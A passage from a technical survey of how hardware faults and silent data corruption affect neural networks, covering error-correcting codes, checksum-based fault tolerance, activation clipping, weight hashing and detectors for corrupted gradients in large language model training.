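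Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, report an overhead of 12.5% more storage and almost no extra arithmetic. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) describes a method called MATE that needs no extra storage. It puts check bits in place of the lowest fraction bits of each floating-point weight, which barely affect accuracy.

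The code's limit is arithmetical. If each bit is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of two or more errors in a 64-bit word is

$$1 - (1-p)^{64} - 64\,p\,(1-p)^{63}.$$

At a bit error rate of 1%, a 64-bit word has no errors with probability 52.6%, exactly one with probability 34.0%, and two or more with probability 13.5%. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* uses the 13.5% figure to argue that ordinary ECC cannot support chips that run at very low voltage. The check bits can also flip, which raises the probability of two or more errors to 16.2% for the full 72 bits. Even at 13.5%, a network with a million 8-bit weights, packed eight to a word, would have about 17,000 words that ECC could not correct. Such words are rare at low error rates because their probability falls with the square of the bit error rate. At an error rate of one in a million, the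 same network would have about one chance in 4,000 of containing even one.

One particle can flip several neighbouring memory cells, so real errors are not always independent. Designers therefore interleave words so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. Ma and Bloom tested interleaved SECDED on small networks with 8-bit weights that predict quantities such as house prices. In their simulation, a third of strikes flipped more than one bit. With up to 1% of bits wrong, the code removed about half of the extra prediction error in the median case. Averaged over the full range of error rates, up to every bit being hit, it removed almost none.

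Their own method, Projection Healing, targets this heavier damage. During training, it pushes each row of weights to fit a mixture of 32 smooth cosine waves. At runtime, a badly corrupted weight stands out from the fitted curve, and the software replaces it with an estimate from the rest of the row. With this repair, the networks tolerated about twice as many wrong bits before their error rose by 50%, whereas SECDED raised the number they could tolerate by only 7%. But the repair takes 2 to 2.5 times the normal arithmetic, and it does not work on networks trained in the ordinary way.

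Ma and Bloom estimate that in low Earth orbit their most fragile network would take 1.7 years to become 5% less accurate without protection and 6.0 years with healing. The same conversion gives 5.2 years with ECC. But the healed network starts with about 12% more error than the ordinary one, so ECC looks like the better choice in that orbit. At airliner altitude, 10,000 hours of flight would flip about four bits in ten million, far too few to justify healing.

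ECC cannot detect a wrong result from a multiplier, because the memory stores whatever the multiplier produces. An attacker who can flip several bits in one word can also defeat ECC.

### Running the computation more than once

The obvious way to check arithmetic is to repeat it. Double execution compares two results and raises an alarm if they differ, but the comparison doesn't show which is right, so the system has to run again or stop. Triple execution takes a majority vote, so the system can continue. In hardware, repetition requires two or three copies of the circuit plus the parts that compare their results. Running the 25.5-millisecond detector twice on one processor would take 51 milliseconds, well past the deadline.

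Repeating a computation doesn't reveal an error that affects both copies in the same way. A multiplier with a stuck bit gives the same wrong answer each time, and two chips that read the same corrupted weight produce the same wrong result. Good coverage therefore requires separate circuits and separate memories, which take more hardware than reusing one circuit or sharing a memory.

Some schemes save computation by repeating only part of the work. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) describes one in which a small checker network verifies the main network's answers. If the two disagree, the main network runs again and the system accepts its new answer. Rerunning the network can clear a transient fault, but a flipped weight will produce the same error again. Another scheme, which Liu and colleagues include in their survey, replaces one large network with several small ones that vote.

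Huang and colleagues propose generating only the first word of a language model's answer twice, because errors at that point did the most damage on multiple-choice questions. The second attempt reuses the computation on the prompt, so it adds one step to an answer that may take hundreds. Both attempts would share any error in that computation or in the weights, so repeating the word would not reveal it.

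### Checking a matrix product with sums

Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which has a much cheaper check than repetition. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced it in 1984 as algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT). Take the product

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{bmatrix}.$$

The columns of the first matrix sum to 4 and 6. Multiplying (4, 6) by the second matrix gives (62, 72). These should equal the column sums of the product, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The rows of the second matrix sum to 11 and 15. Multiplying the first matrix by (11, 15) gives (41, 93), which should equal the row sums of the product.

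Suppose a fault turns 50 into 58. The second column now sums to 80 instead of the predicted 72, and the second row sums to 101 instead of 93. The faulty entry is where that row and column cross, and both sums are 8 too high, so the software subtracts 8 from the entry and recovers 50.

For two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the row check requires less than 0.1% as much arithmetic as the product itself. Thibaut Marty and colleagues used ABFT to run accelerators faster than their rated speed. According to Liu and colleagues, the checks caught the resulting timing errors, and throughput rose by up to 60%.

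Several errors at once can defeat the repair. If 19 and 50 both come out 8 too high, both row totals and both column totals are 8 too high. Errors of the same size in 22 and 43 would produce the same pattern, so the software can detect the errors but not locate them. This matters in practice because beam tests have shown that radiation often corrupts a whole block of outputs. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) presents a code that repairs some error patterns that earlier schemes cannot.

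*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a way to locate an error using row checks alone. It uses a second sum in which each entry is multiplied by its position. For the faulty row (43, 58), the plain sum is 8 too high. The weighted sum, 43 + 2 × 58 = 159, is 16 above the predicted 143. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, so the error is in the second position. The method assumes at most one error per row. In a longer row, two equal errors in the first and third positions would also give 2, and the software would wrongly change the second entry.

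The errors the check can catch also depend on when the software computes the sums. If a weight was already wrong by then, the product and the prediction both use the wrong value and agree, so the check misses the error. Sums saved from a clean copy of the weights would reveal it.

ABFT does not apply directly to steps such as softmax, because they are not linear. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) adapts ABFT to the last multiplication in attention, which combines the softmax shares with the values. The method compares the total of all the outputs with a prediction. It computes both inside hardware for FlashAttention, which processes attention in small blocks. In the example above, the prediction would be 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which matches the total of the four entries.

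### The tolerance for rounding

With integers, the two sides of the check match exactly. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, so the two sides can differ even without a fault. In bfloat16, numbers just above 256 are two apart, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. A checker has to allow for such differences, and any fault that changes the result by less than the allowance goes undetected.

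The classical allowance for rounding error is proportional to $Ku$, where $K$ is the number of products in each sum and $u$ is the format's relative rounding error. The theory behind it requires $Ku \leq 0.01$. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) notes that for $K = 4096$, $Ku$ is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 32 in bfloat16, so the formula gives no usable threshold for bfloat16.

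Khosla instead set a threshold from measurements. He ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random matrices on one GPU, recorded about 80 million row differences, and fitted a statistical model to the largest. The resulting threshold should give one false alarm in a million multiplications. He then flipped bits in the finished products, with 200 trials for each case.

| Bits flipped | Detected, 1 flip | Detected, 2 flips | Detected, 4 flips |
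|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 89.5% | 98% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The check caught 76% of single exponent flips overall, short of the 90% goal Khosla set before collecting data. Most of the pattern is explained by how much a flip changes an entry compared with the check's threshold. A typical entry in these matrices is about 21, and the threshold allows an error of about 13 in a row sum. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its size, so the check should catch it whenever the entry exceeds about 6.6, as roughly 76% of entries do. The check can detect an exponent flip that shrinks an entry to almost nothing only if the entry was above 13. Flips in the lowest fraction bits change a typical entry by less than 1, well below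 the threshold.

Khosla's first analysis also counted some infinite or undefined results as passes, even though these are the most obvious failures. It tested whether the difference exceeded a threshold, and that test returns false when the difference is NaN. A checker has to raise an alarm for any infinite or undefined value.

Results from faulty hardware are less encouraging than those in the table. Khosla cites a test by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues in which checksums in 32-bit arithmetic missed the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production machines. They attribute the misses to errors small enough to pass as rounding.

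Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tested ABFT on language models. They set the tolerance with V-ABFT, which estimates the expected rounding error from each row's mean, minimum and maximum. Checking added about 6–13% to the running time, and computing the tolerance adds more.

They compared it with a simpler rule, that an entry of a matrix product can never exceed the length of its row vector times the length of its column vector. In the earlier example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so their product cannot exceed 50. The rule would catch an erroneous result of 58 but miss one of 42. The limit equals the correct result in this example only because the two vectors point in the same direction. For random vectors of 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 64 times a typical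 entry.

Even so, the rule kept 99% of ABFT's detection ability in the linear layers of four ordinary language models and added less than 5% to the running time. Neither method gave a false alarm. This suggests that ABFT with a safe tolerance caught little besides enormous errors in those models. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where even small errors matter, the rule kept only 55% of ABFT's detection ability.

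Some errors that neither method detected still changed the text. A language model saves the keys and values of earlier words in a cache and reuses them, so one error can affect many later words. When Altenbernd and colleagues made the models recompute the keys and values at every step, fewer faults changed the text, but recomputing loses the time that the cache saves.

### Capping implausible activations

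Range restriction makes no attempt to verify a result. It sets a limit $T$ on each layer's activations and assumes that anything larger is wrong. Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, replaced the ReLU with

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } 0 \leq x \leq T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To choose the limit $T$, they recorded each layer's largest activation on a small set of images. They then injected faults into the weights at several rates and searched for the limit that gave the best accuracy across those rates. The best limit was always below the largest normal activation, even though this meant losing a few genuine values.

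They tested the method on AlexNet, an image classifier, which normally scored 72.8% on small photographs in ten classes. With one weight bit in two million flipped, accuracy averaged 69.4% with the limits and 51.2% without. The limits helped most in the worst cases. At a tenth of that fault rate, accuracy in the worst of 50 trials fell to 13.7% without the limits but stayed close to normal with them.

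Ranger, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, lowers any value above $T$ to $T$, whereas FT-ClipAct replaces it with zero. Suppose $T$ is 10 and a fault turns an activation of 2 into 10³⁸. FT-ClipAct outputs 0, an error of 2, and Ranger outputs 10, an error of 8. But if a genuine activation reaches 10.5, Ranger lowers it by only 0.5, while FT-ClipAct still sets it to 0. Neither tool corrects a fault that turns 2 into 6, because 6 is below $T$.

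Chen and colleagues argue that the network can usually tolerate the errors that get through. Most of its operations are monotone, meaning that a larger input either never gives a smaller output or never gives a larger one, so an error that starts small is less likely to become large at the output. They took the limits from the largest activations in the training data and also applied them to some layers between the activation functions, where a single error can spread to many values.

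Across eight networks, Ranger cut the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% for classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% for networks that steer a car. It added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce accuracy. In one case, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger corrected it to 156.91°. The tests assumed that each run had one fault, in the arithmetic circuits, and that ECC or a simpler parity check protected the memory.

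A single limit for a whole layer is loose for units whose normal values are much smaller than their neighbours'. *FitAct* (2021) therefore sets finer-grained limits and tunes them after ordinary training.

Another option is an activation function with a built-in limit, such as the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tried this in their road-scene network. Bit flips caused fewer errors, but the network labelled the scene less accurately and needed five times as many passes through the training data. After compression for a small device, the sigmoid version scored 81.0 and the ReLU version 88.4 on the overlap between predicted and true regions, weighted towards rare classes. The sigmoid version also kept four times as many parameters, leaving more bits for particles to hit. The device's accelerator could not compute a sigmoid, so a slower general-purpose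 processor had to compute it.

Range restriction seems less useful when weights are small integers. In Ma and Bloom's tests with 8-bit weights, clipping and Ranger left the extra error almost unchanged. The number format is probably the main reason, since an 8-bit weight cannot produce the huge values that a limit would remove. Ma and Bloom suggest that limits suit classifiers better than networks that predict a quantity, where the exact size of an activation matters. This probably explains less of the result, because Ranger did help the steering networks, which also predict a quantity.

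### Protecting only the most sensitive parts

Full protection often takes more resources than a small device can spare, so engineers may reserve it for the bits, layers or units that matter most. In Ma and Bloom's networks, the top bit of an 8-bit weight accounted for 55.5% of the damage from single flips, the next bit for 31.6%, and the other six together for 12.8%. Applying ECC to the top bit alone added 2% to storage and, at low error rates, removed 36% of the extra error in the median case. Full SECDED removed 51% but needed about six times as much added storage.

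The same approach works for whole layers. Liu and colleagues describe a design that triplicates only the vulnerable layers, and another that assigns important neurons to a hardened part of the chip. For language models, Huang and colleagues suggest checksums only for layers that keep their data the same length or shorten it, since layers that lengthen it spread errors thinly. All these designs depend on correctly ranking the network's parts by their sensitivity to errors. Studies disagree about which blocks of a language model are most sensitive, and Ma and Bloom cite work in which an error in a higher bit was often less damaging than one in a lower bit, so the ranking has to come from tests on the particular network.

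When faults are permanent, the engineer can find the broken units and stop using them. One design adds a bypass to each multiplying unit, so that a faulty one contributes zero. In a grid of 65,536 units that each hold one weight at a time, bypassing four removes about 0.006% of the weights, which does far less harm than letting those four units keep producing wrong numbers. With more faults the loss of accuracy can still be substantial, so the designers retrained the network around the missing units, which must be done separately for every damaged chip.

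HyCA, an accelerator design, avoids the retraining by using a row of spare units beside the main grid to recompute the faulty units' outputs. The spares can replace units anywhere in the grid, but they add circuitry and can keep up with only a limited number of faults.

### Signatures of the stored weights

Weights do not change during inference, so a device can check them by computing a short signature and comparing it with one from a clean copy. HASHTAG does this with an 8-bit hash. It starts with a table $T$ that lists the numbers 0 to 255 in random order, and updates the hash $h$ with each weight $x$ in turn:

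$$h \leftarrow T[h \oplus x],$$

where $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If one weight changes, $h$ changes at that point. Every later step maps different inputs to different outputs, so the final hash is certain to differ too. If two or more weights in a layer change, a later change can cancel an earlier one, with a probability of 1 in 256. With two such layers, the chance of missing both is 1 in 65,536.

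Hashing every layer takes time, so Javaheripi and Koushanfar hash only the most sensitive ones. They score each weight $w$ by $(w \, \partial L/\partial w)^2$, which estimates how much the loss $L$ would change if the weight's sign flipped, and rank the layers by the average of their five highest scores. They tested the method against 50 attacks on each of six image classifiers, where each attack flips a few well-chosen bits. Hashing between one and five layers detected every attack, with no false alarms. It took less than 1% of the network's running time on an embedded GPU and at most 1.3 kilobytes of storage.

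An earlier method, RADAR, uses checksums on groups of weights in every layer. It detected 96–97.5% of the flipped bits and added 2–5% to the running time. Its checksums can miss an even number of flips when the changes cancel out.

HASHTAG's perfect score depends on the attack hitting at least one hashed layer. For MobileNetV2, the classifier with the most layers, hashing five of its 53 layers was enough because the standard attack concentrates on sensitive layers. Radiation can flip bits in any layer, so protecting against random flips would require hashing all of them. The hash also cannot detect errors in activations or arithmetic. Nor can it repair weights, so after an alarm the device has to reload the network from a clean copy.

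## Silent errors during training

Silent data corruption (SDC) can enter a network's weights during training and stay there. A device that only runs a network can compare its weights with a clean copy, but no such copy exists during training because the weights change at every step and nobody knows in advance what they should become. Large language models are the most exposed, since training one can occupy thousands of accelerators for months.

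### How a wrong gradient spreads and persists

In each training step, the backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then moves each weight in the direction that should lower the loss. A fault in the backward pass corrupts gradients directly, while a fault in the forward pass corrupts activations, from which the backward pass computes wrong gradients.

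AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight. With the settings that Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) chose in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, and leaving out some small corrections, the rule is

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2, \qquad \Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},$$

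where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose a fault produces one enormous gradient $g$. At that step $m$ is about $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ about $0.032g$, so the weight moves by about $3.2\eta$, however large $g$ is. That is only a few times a normal step. But $m$ loses just 10% of its size per step, so it keeps pushing the weight in the same direction, for a total of about $32\eta$. Meanwhile $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 1,400 steps to halve, and while it is too large, the weight hardly responds to correct gradients.

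If $g$ exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, its square is too large for a 32-bit number and $v$ becomes infinite. Every later update to the weight is then zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall in this way when they switched off gradient clipping, but it continued with clipping on. Clipping scales down all the gradients if their combined size (the norm) exceeds a threshold. If the norm itself overflows to infinity, the scaling factor becomes zero. The step then loses all its gradients, including the correct ones, and the optimizer updates the weights using only its old averages.

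Large runs use data parallelism, in which many workers hold copies of the model, process different examples and average their gradients. Averaging dilutes modest errors. If one worker in 1,000 computes a gradient twice as large as it should be, the average changes by about 0.1%. But an error of 10³⁰ is still 10²⁷ after division by 1,000. Every worker then applies the same wrong update, so the copies stay identical and comparing their weights would not reveal the error.

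### How often it happens

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, the cluster had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* that Meta attributed six job interruptions in that period to silent corruption. That is one every nine days, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, not counting errors that nobody noticed. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while training Gemini.

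ByteDance used a detector called AEGIS to look for such errors while its models trained. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. The rate per GPU-hour is nearly twice Meta's, which is plausible because most of the 18 incidents did not trigger the training software's own alarms. The two companies' hardware may also differ.

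All 18 incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs, and the errors recurred on the same devices, so radiation does not explain them. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a second ByteDance team (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs and traced when confirmed cases first appeared. A quarter appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of it, 10% within six months and 40% after around a year. Once a GPU began to make errors, its error rate usually rose. The manufacturer's analysis points to electrical stress from heavy use, which gradually changes the resistance of the circuits.

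Tests before deployment can't catch GPUs that become defective a year later, and they also miss some that are already defective. In the two ByteDance papers, Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues say that hardware diagnostic suites catch about 70%. The tests may differ, and both figures depend on how many defective GPUs ByteDance found by other means, so neither is a firm estimate.

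Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions of any kind while the cluster trained the Muse Wonder models, and more than 54,000 after later fixes. The Llama 3 figures imply about 51,000 GPU-hours per unexpected failure. If the two counts are comparable, interruptions per GPU have barely declined, while clusters have grown many times larger. At the improved rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour. Even so, Meta reports goodput, roughly the share of computing that advances the training, of more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning.

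Meta achieves this partly by keeping spare GPUs idle. The Register described the arrangement in October 2026, and the Russian trade site ServerNews summarised its report in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026). Of every 72 linked GPUs, 64 work and eight are spares. When a working GPU fails, the job still stops, but a spare replaces it and training resumes sooner. ServerNews also reports that interruptions per 8,000 GPUs fell in a year from about 1,000 a day to about 11. Eleven a day is one interruption every 17,000 GPU-hours or so. Meta's own figure is 47,000, so the two probably cover different periods or kinds of interruption. Spares help with silent corruption only after someone has identified the faulty GPU.

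### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed tests for silent corruption. Some had passed the same tests earlier and started failing after being used for training. The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, with the same data in the same order. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy servers produced bit-for-bit identical results, and any difference within a pair had to come from a hardware error.

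Errors accumulate, so a simple comparison would soon mix new errors with the effects of old ones. The team used two synchronization schemes to separate them. In the finer scheme, the nodes compared results after every attention or feed-forward computation, in both the forward and backward passes, and the faulty node then copied the healthy node's values. Each comparison therefore captured only errors from the latest computation. In the coarser scheme, the faulty node ran a whole training step before receiving the healthy node's weights, which isolated the error in one step's gradients.

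With the finer scheme, 12 of the 15 nodes made errors, at very different rates. The table gives five examples. The gradient error is the size of the difference between the faulty and correct gradients at the worst step, as a percentage of the correct gradients' norm.

| Node | Wrong values per million, forward attention | Worst gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 28,900 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 4,780 | 1.0% |
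| 1 | 15.5 | 3.7% |
| 14 | 0.000065 | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2% |

The errors came in bursts, with long stretches in which nothing went wrong. Nodes 10 and 11 were worst in the first few steps, perhaps because starting a run loads the whole system heavily. Some errors were large. On Node 9, wrong values in one forward step differed from the correct ones by an average factor of up to 200, and in the backward pass by up to about 10¹³. (A relative error that large may only mean that the correct value was close to zero.)

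The number of wrong values poorly predicted the gradient error. Node 14 made almost no errors under the finer scheme but matched Node 1's gradient error under the coarser one, where its gradients were wrong at every step. Ma and colleagues suspect that the frequent comparisons reduced the errors by leaving the accelerators less busy. The measured mismatch frequencies may therefore be lower than they would be in ordinary training.

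To measure the accumulated effect, the team trained models without synchronization. Every faulty node had nearly the same loss as the healthy one, but their weights drifted steadily apart. Node 13's weights showed no difference for 450 steps, then began to drift quickly too. Most nodes drifted at similar rates even though their errors differed enormously in frequency and size. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only nudges training onto another path, and that the shape of the loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights) determines how fast the paths diverge, which makes drift alone weak evidence of harm.

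The fine-tuning results support this reading, with one bad exception. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, the model trained on the healthy node scored 90.8%. Models from most faulty nodes scored within about one point of that, and their answers differed from the healthy model's on at most 6.2% of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the answers.

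The loss spiked during fine-tuning on several faulty nodes. It had time to recover on Nodes 4 and 7, but on Node 6 the spike came near the end of training, and the final model answered every CosmosQA question incorrectly. The original model had scored 56% before fine-tuning. The same node produced normal models for mathematics and science questions.

No spikes occurred in the pre-training experiments, which were short and used modest models on one node at a time. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, a later study on faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is, and reported NaNs when training larger models. Small-scale results may therefore understate the danger to large models. But Ma and colleagues computed each whole model on the faulty node, whereas in a large run the correct gradients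 from many other workers would dilute that node's errors.

### Choosing where the fault strikes

Faulty nodes make errors in unknown places at unpredictable times, so researchers inject errors deliberately to learn which ones matter. Altenbernd and colleagues did this while training language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They intercepted matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU, flipped a chosen bit of an input and restored it afterwards.

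Only faults in exponent bits measurably changed the final loss, as the arithmetic of bfloat16 suggests. The backward pass was far more sensitive to faults than the forward pass. The gradient norm was normally about 2, and faults in the backward pass raised it to anywhere from 100 to 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. Faults in the forward pass never raised the gradient norm to these levels. They could raise attention scores as high as 10²⁰, but the loss usually returned to normal at once.

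Frequent faults did much more damage than rare ones. One type of backward fault raised the final loss from 4.30 to 7.38 when it struck at every step and to 4.77 when it struck at one step in ten. At one step in 1,000, it had no measurable effect. A fault that lasted nine consecutive steps raised the loss by 0.05, and one that lasted a single step left it unchanged.

Xia and colleagues injected errors at more places and tested whether the damage lasted. They trained two small language models and injected errors into one of the repeated blocks in each. In 1% of training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values in the output of one component of the block, or in the matching gradients. They recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end, and compared both with the differences between repeated fault-free runs.

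In the forward pass, the two measures ranked the components differently. Errors in the values that attention averages and in the feed-forward step caused the largest immediate rises in loss, which then faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first, because softmax damps them, but left the largest deviation at the end. Xia and colleagues explain that the model briefly attends to the wrong words and learns from the result, so the fault alters training without a visible jump in the loss. The pattern held when they used another layer, made faults ten times rarer or corrupted a fixed share of each output. In the backward pass, most components were about equally sensitive.

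The two studies seem to disagree about the forward pass, where Altenbernd and colleagues found little lasting effect. Much of the disagreement may come from the size of the change each study could detect. Altenbernd and colleagues counted a change in loss only if it exceeded the variation between random seeds, about 0.006. In Xia and colleagues' fault-free runs, the final losses differed by less than 0.0005. A lasting rise of 0.002 would therefore be clear in Xia's experiment but too small to count in Altenbernd's. Xia and colleagues also corrupted many more values at once.

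### Where injected faults differ from real ones

Fault injection shows which errors are dangerous, but researchers have to assume what the errors look like. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a GPU that had corrupted a training run. Where the correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity. The errors occurred only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When the team trained a small language model on the GPU 50 times, only one run went wrong. Random bit flips do not reproduce this dependence on the data, which could cause a real fault to affect the same calculation repeatedly.

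Real faults also occur in circuits that the injection studies did not target. Altenbernd and colleagues injected their faults into matrix units, but Zheng and colleagues found that units for complex mathematical functions failed more often. This may help explain why checksums on matrix products missed the corruption on nearly all of the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues studied.

Hardware faults that corrupt integers can look like software bugs. In a mixture-of-experts model at ByteDance, one such fault corrupted the bookkeeping that assigns words to experts. The program crashed later, at a line of correct code, with an error message about mismatched array sizes. In such cases, engineers can spend days or weeks looking for a bug in the software.

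The injected fault rates were also far higher than real ones. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their rates as stress tests. Even one fault per 100 steps is very frequent for a single GPU, given that ByteDance saw one incident in about two million GPU-hours, although a single incident may involve many wrong values. Nobody has yet measured how a realistic fault rate affects the final quality of a full-sized model, which would require training the model twice.

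For choosing defences, the real cases are better evidence of how faults behave, and the injection studies are better evidence of which calculations most need protection. Both kinds of study show that silent errors do not reliably show up in the loss curve. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the loss on Node 10 never spiked, even though the node corrupted results throughout.

### Checks that run alongside training

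The cheapest defence is to watch for a sudden rise in the loss or for any NaN or infinity. The gradient norm gives an earlier signal, but it can also jump in healthy training. Altenbernd and colleagues therefore combined it with the size of the weight updates. Let $R_t$ be the typical update in whichever group of weights moves most at step $t$. Their detector raises an alarm when

$$|R_t - R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}},$$

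where $\mu$ is the average change in $R$ during the early warm-up phase, $\Delta G_t$ is the rise in the gradient norm and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. The more the norm jumps, the smaller the change in updates needed for an alarm. The software then repeats the step.

The team injected faults about once every 100 steps into the calculations where they did the most harm. After 10,000 steps, the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model was 3.34 with faults and 3.26 without them. Each undetected fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. With the detector, the loss was again 3.26, and the running time increased by about 1%. However, the team switched off the faults while the software repeated a step, so the second attempt was always correct, whereas a defective GPU could make another error during the repeat.

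Xia and colleagues designed TrainSDC, which protects training with two checks and a recovery procedure. It computes queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, because errors there would not show up in later signals. To catch other forward errors, it measures how much the activations grow across a residual connection and compares each worker's growth with the median of the others. If either check raises an alarm, the software discards the step's gradients and repeats the step.

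The third part protects the backward pass without detecting errors. TrainSDC multiplies the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 2¹⁵, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. While the gradients are scaled, their exponents contain more 1s, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to enlarge it. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent bits 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies it by 65,536. After scaling, the exponent bits are 01111010, and the same flip divides it by 65,536. Scaling does not protect the top exponent bit, which stays 0 unless the scaled gradient reaches 2.

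Xia and colleagues compared TrainSDC with other methods on two models, which used the Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B architectures. They injected an average of about one fault per training step. Light faults corrupted 10 values and heavy faults corrupted 100,000. ATTNChecker uses checksums to correct extreme errors in attention. LLMFT feeds training statistics to a learned fault detector. Each table cell gives the Llama result, then the Qwen result.

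| Method | Added running time | Rise in final loss, light faults | Rise in final loss, heavy faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 0.017 / 0.023 | Training failed |
| NaN and infinity check | Almost none | 0.017 / 0.023 | 0.118 / 0.127 |
| ATTNChecker | 7.65% / 36.7% | 0.018 / 0.021 | 0.107 / 0.126 |
| LLMFT | 13.5% / 5.62% | 0.017 / 0.022 | 0.094 / 0.105 |
| Update-size detector | 12.1% / 11.2% | 0.011 / 0.014 | 0.005 / 0.004 |
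| TrainSDC | 1.65% / 6.76% | Below 0.0001 | 0.0006 / 0.0006 |

ATTNChecker leaves most of the model unprotected, so its weak result is unsurprising. Altenbernd and colleagues' update-size detector did better against heavy faults, probably because they trigger its alarm more reliably. It added far more running time here than in its designers' own test. The training steps here were much smaller, and a check that runs once per update takes up a larger share of a short step. TrainSDC's designers ran the comparison themselves, on the kind of fault they had built TrainSDC for.

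When TrainSDC's parts were tested separately on the Llama model, most of the benefit against light faults came from protecting the backward pass, where Altenbernd and colleagues also found the greater danger. Gradient scaling, which protects that pass, lowered the rise in loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003 on its own. Recomputing queries and keys alone lowered it only to 0.0169, although query and key errors do the most lasting harm in the forward pass. Against heavy faults, no single part was enough. TrainSDC's alarms missed more than half of the light forward faults, which evidently did little damage.

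Computing everything twice would check the whole model, but it normally takes about twice the work. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses repetition already present in training. To save memory, large runs discard many activations after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. *SpareTrain* compares the two results and runs the remaining duplicate calculations when GPUs would otherwise be idle. Full duplication then adds 3–14% overhead on up to 32 GPUs.

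AEGIS repeats calculations in the same way, but not all of them. It compares fingerprints where training already recomputes a result, and uses checksums elsewhere. Ordinary checksums work poorly in bfloat16 because of rounding, so AEGIS uses the higher precision with which GPUs add up products internally. When a result looks suspicious, training continues while the software saves what it needs to repeat the calculation. It repeats the calculation in the next idle period and reports an error only if the two results differ in at least one bit.

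AEGIS added 0.86% to the running time of jobs with around 10,000 GPUs. Its results are the strongest field evidence for any of these methods, because the 18 errors were real and occurred in ByteDance's own training runs. Other checks later found only one incident that AEGIS had missed, which suggests good coverage but does not establish it, because errors that no method detected would not be counted.

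Ma and colleagues suggest comparing results from different machines, which would also expose a GPU that repeats its errors exactly. At each step, one spare worker would repeat the work of a different regular worker. With 1,000 workers, however, each would be checked only once every 1,000 steps. If a faulty worker errs in one step in 1,000, the spare would catch an error about once in a million steps.

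### Finding the faulty GPU and going back

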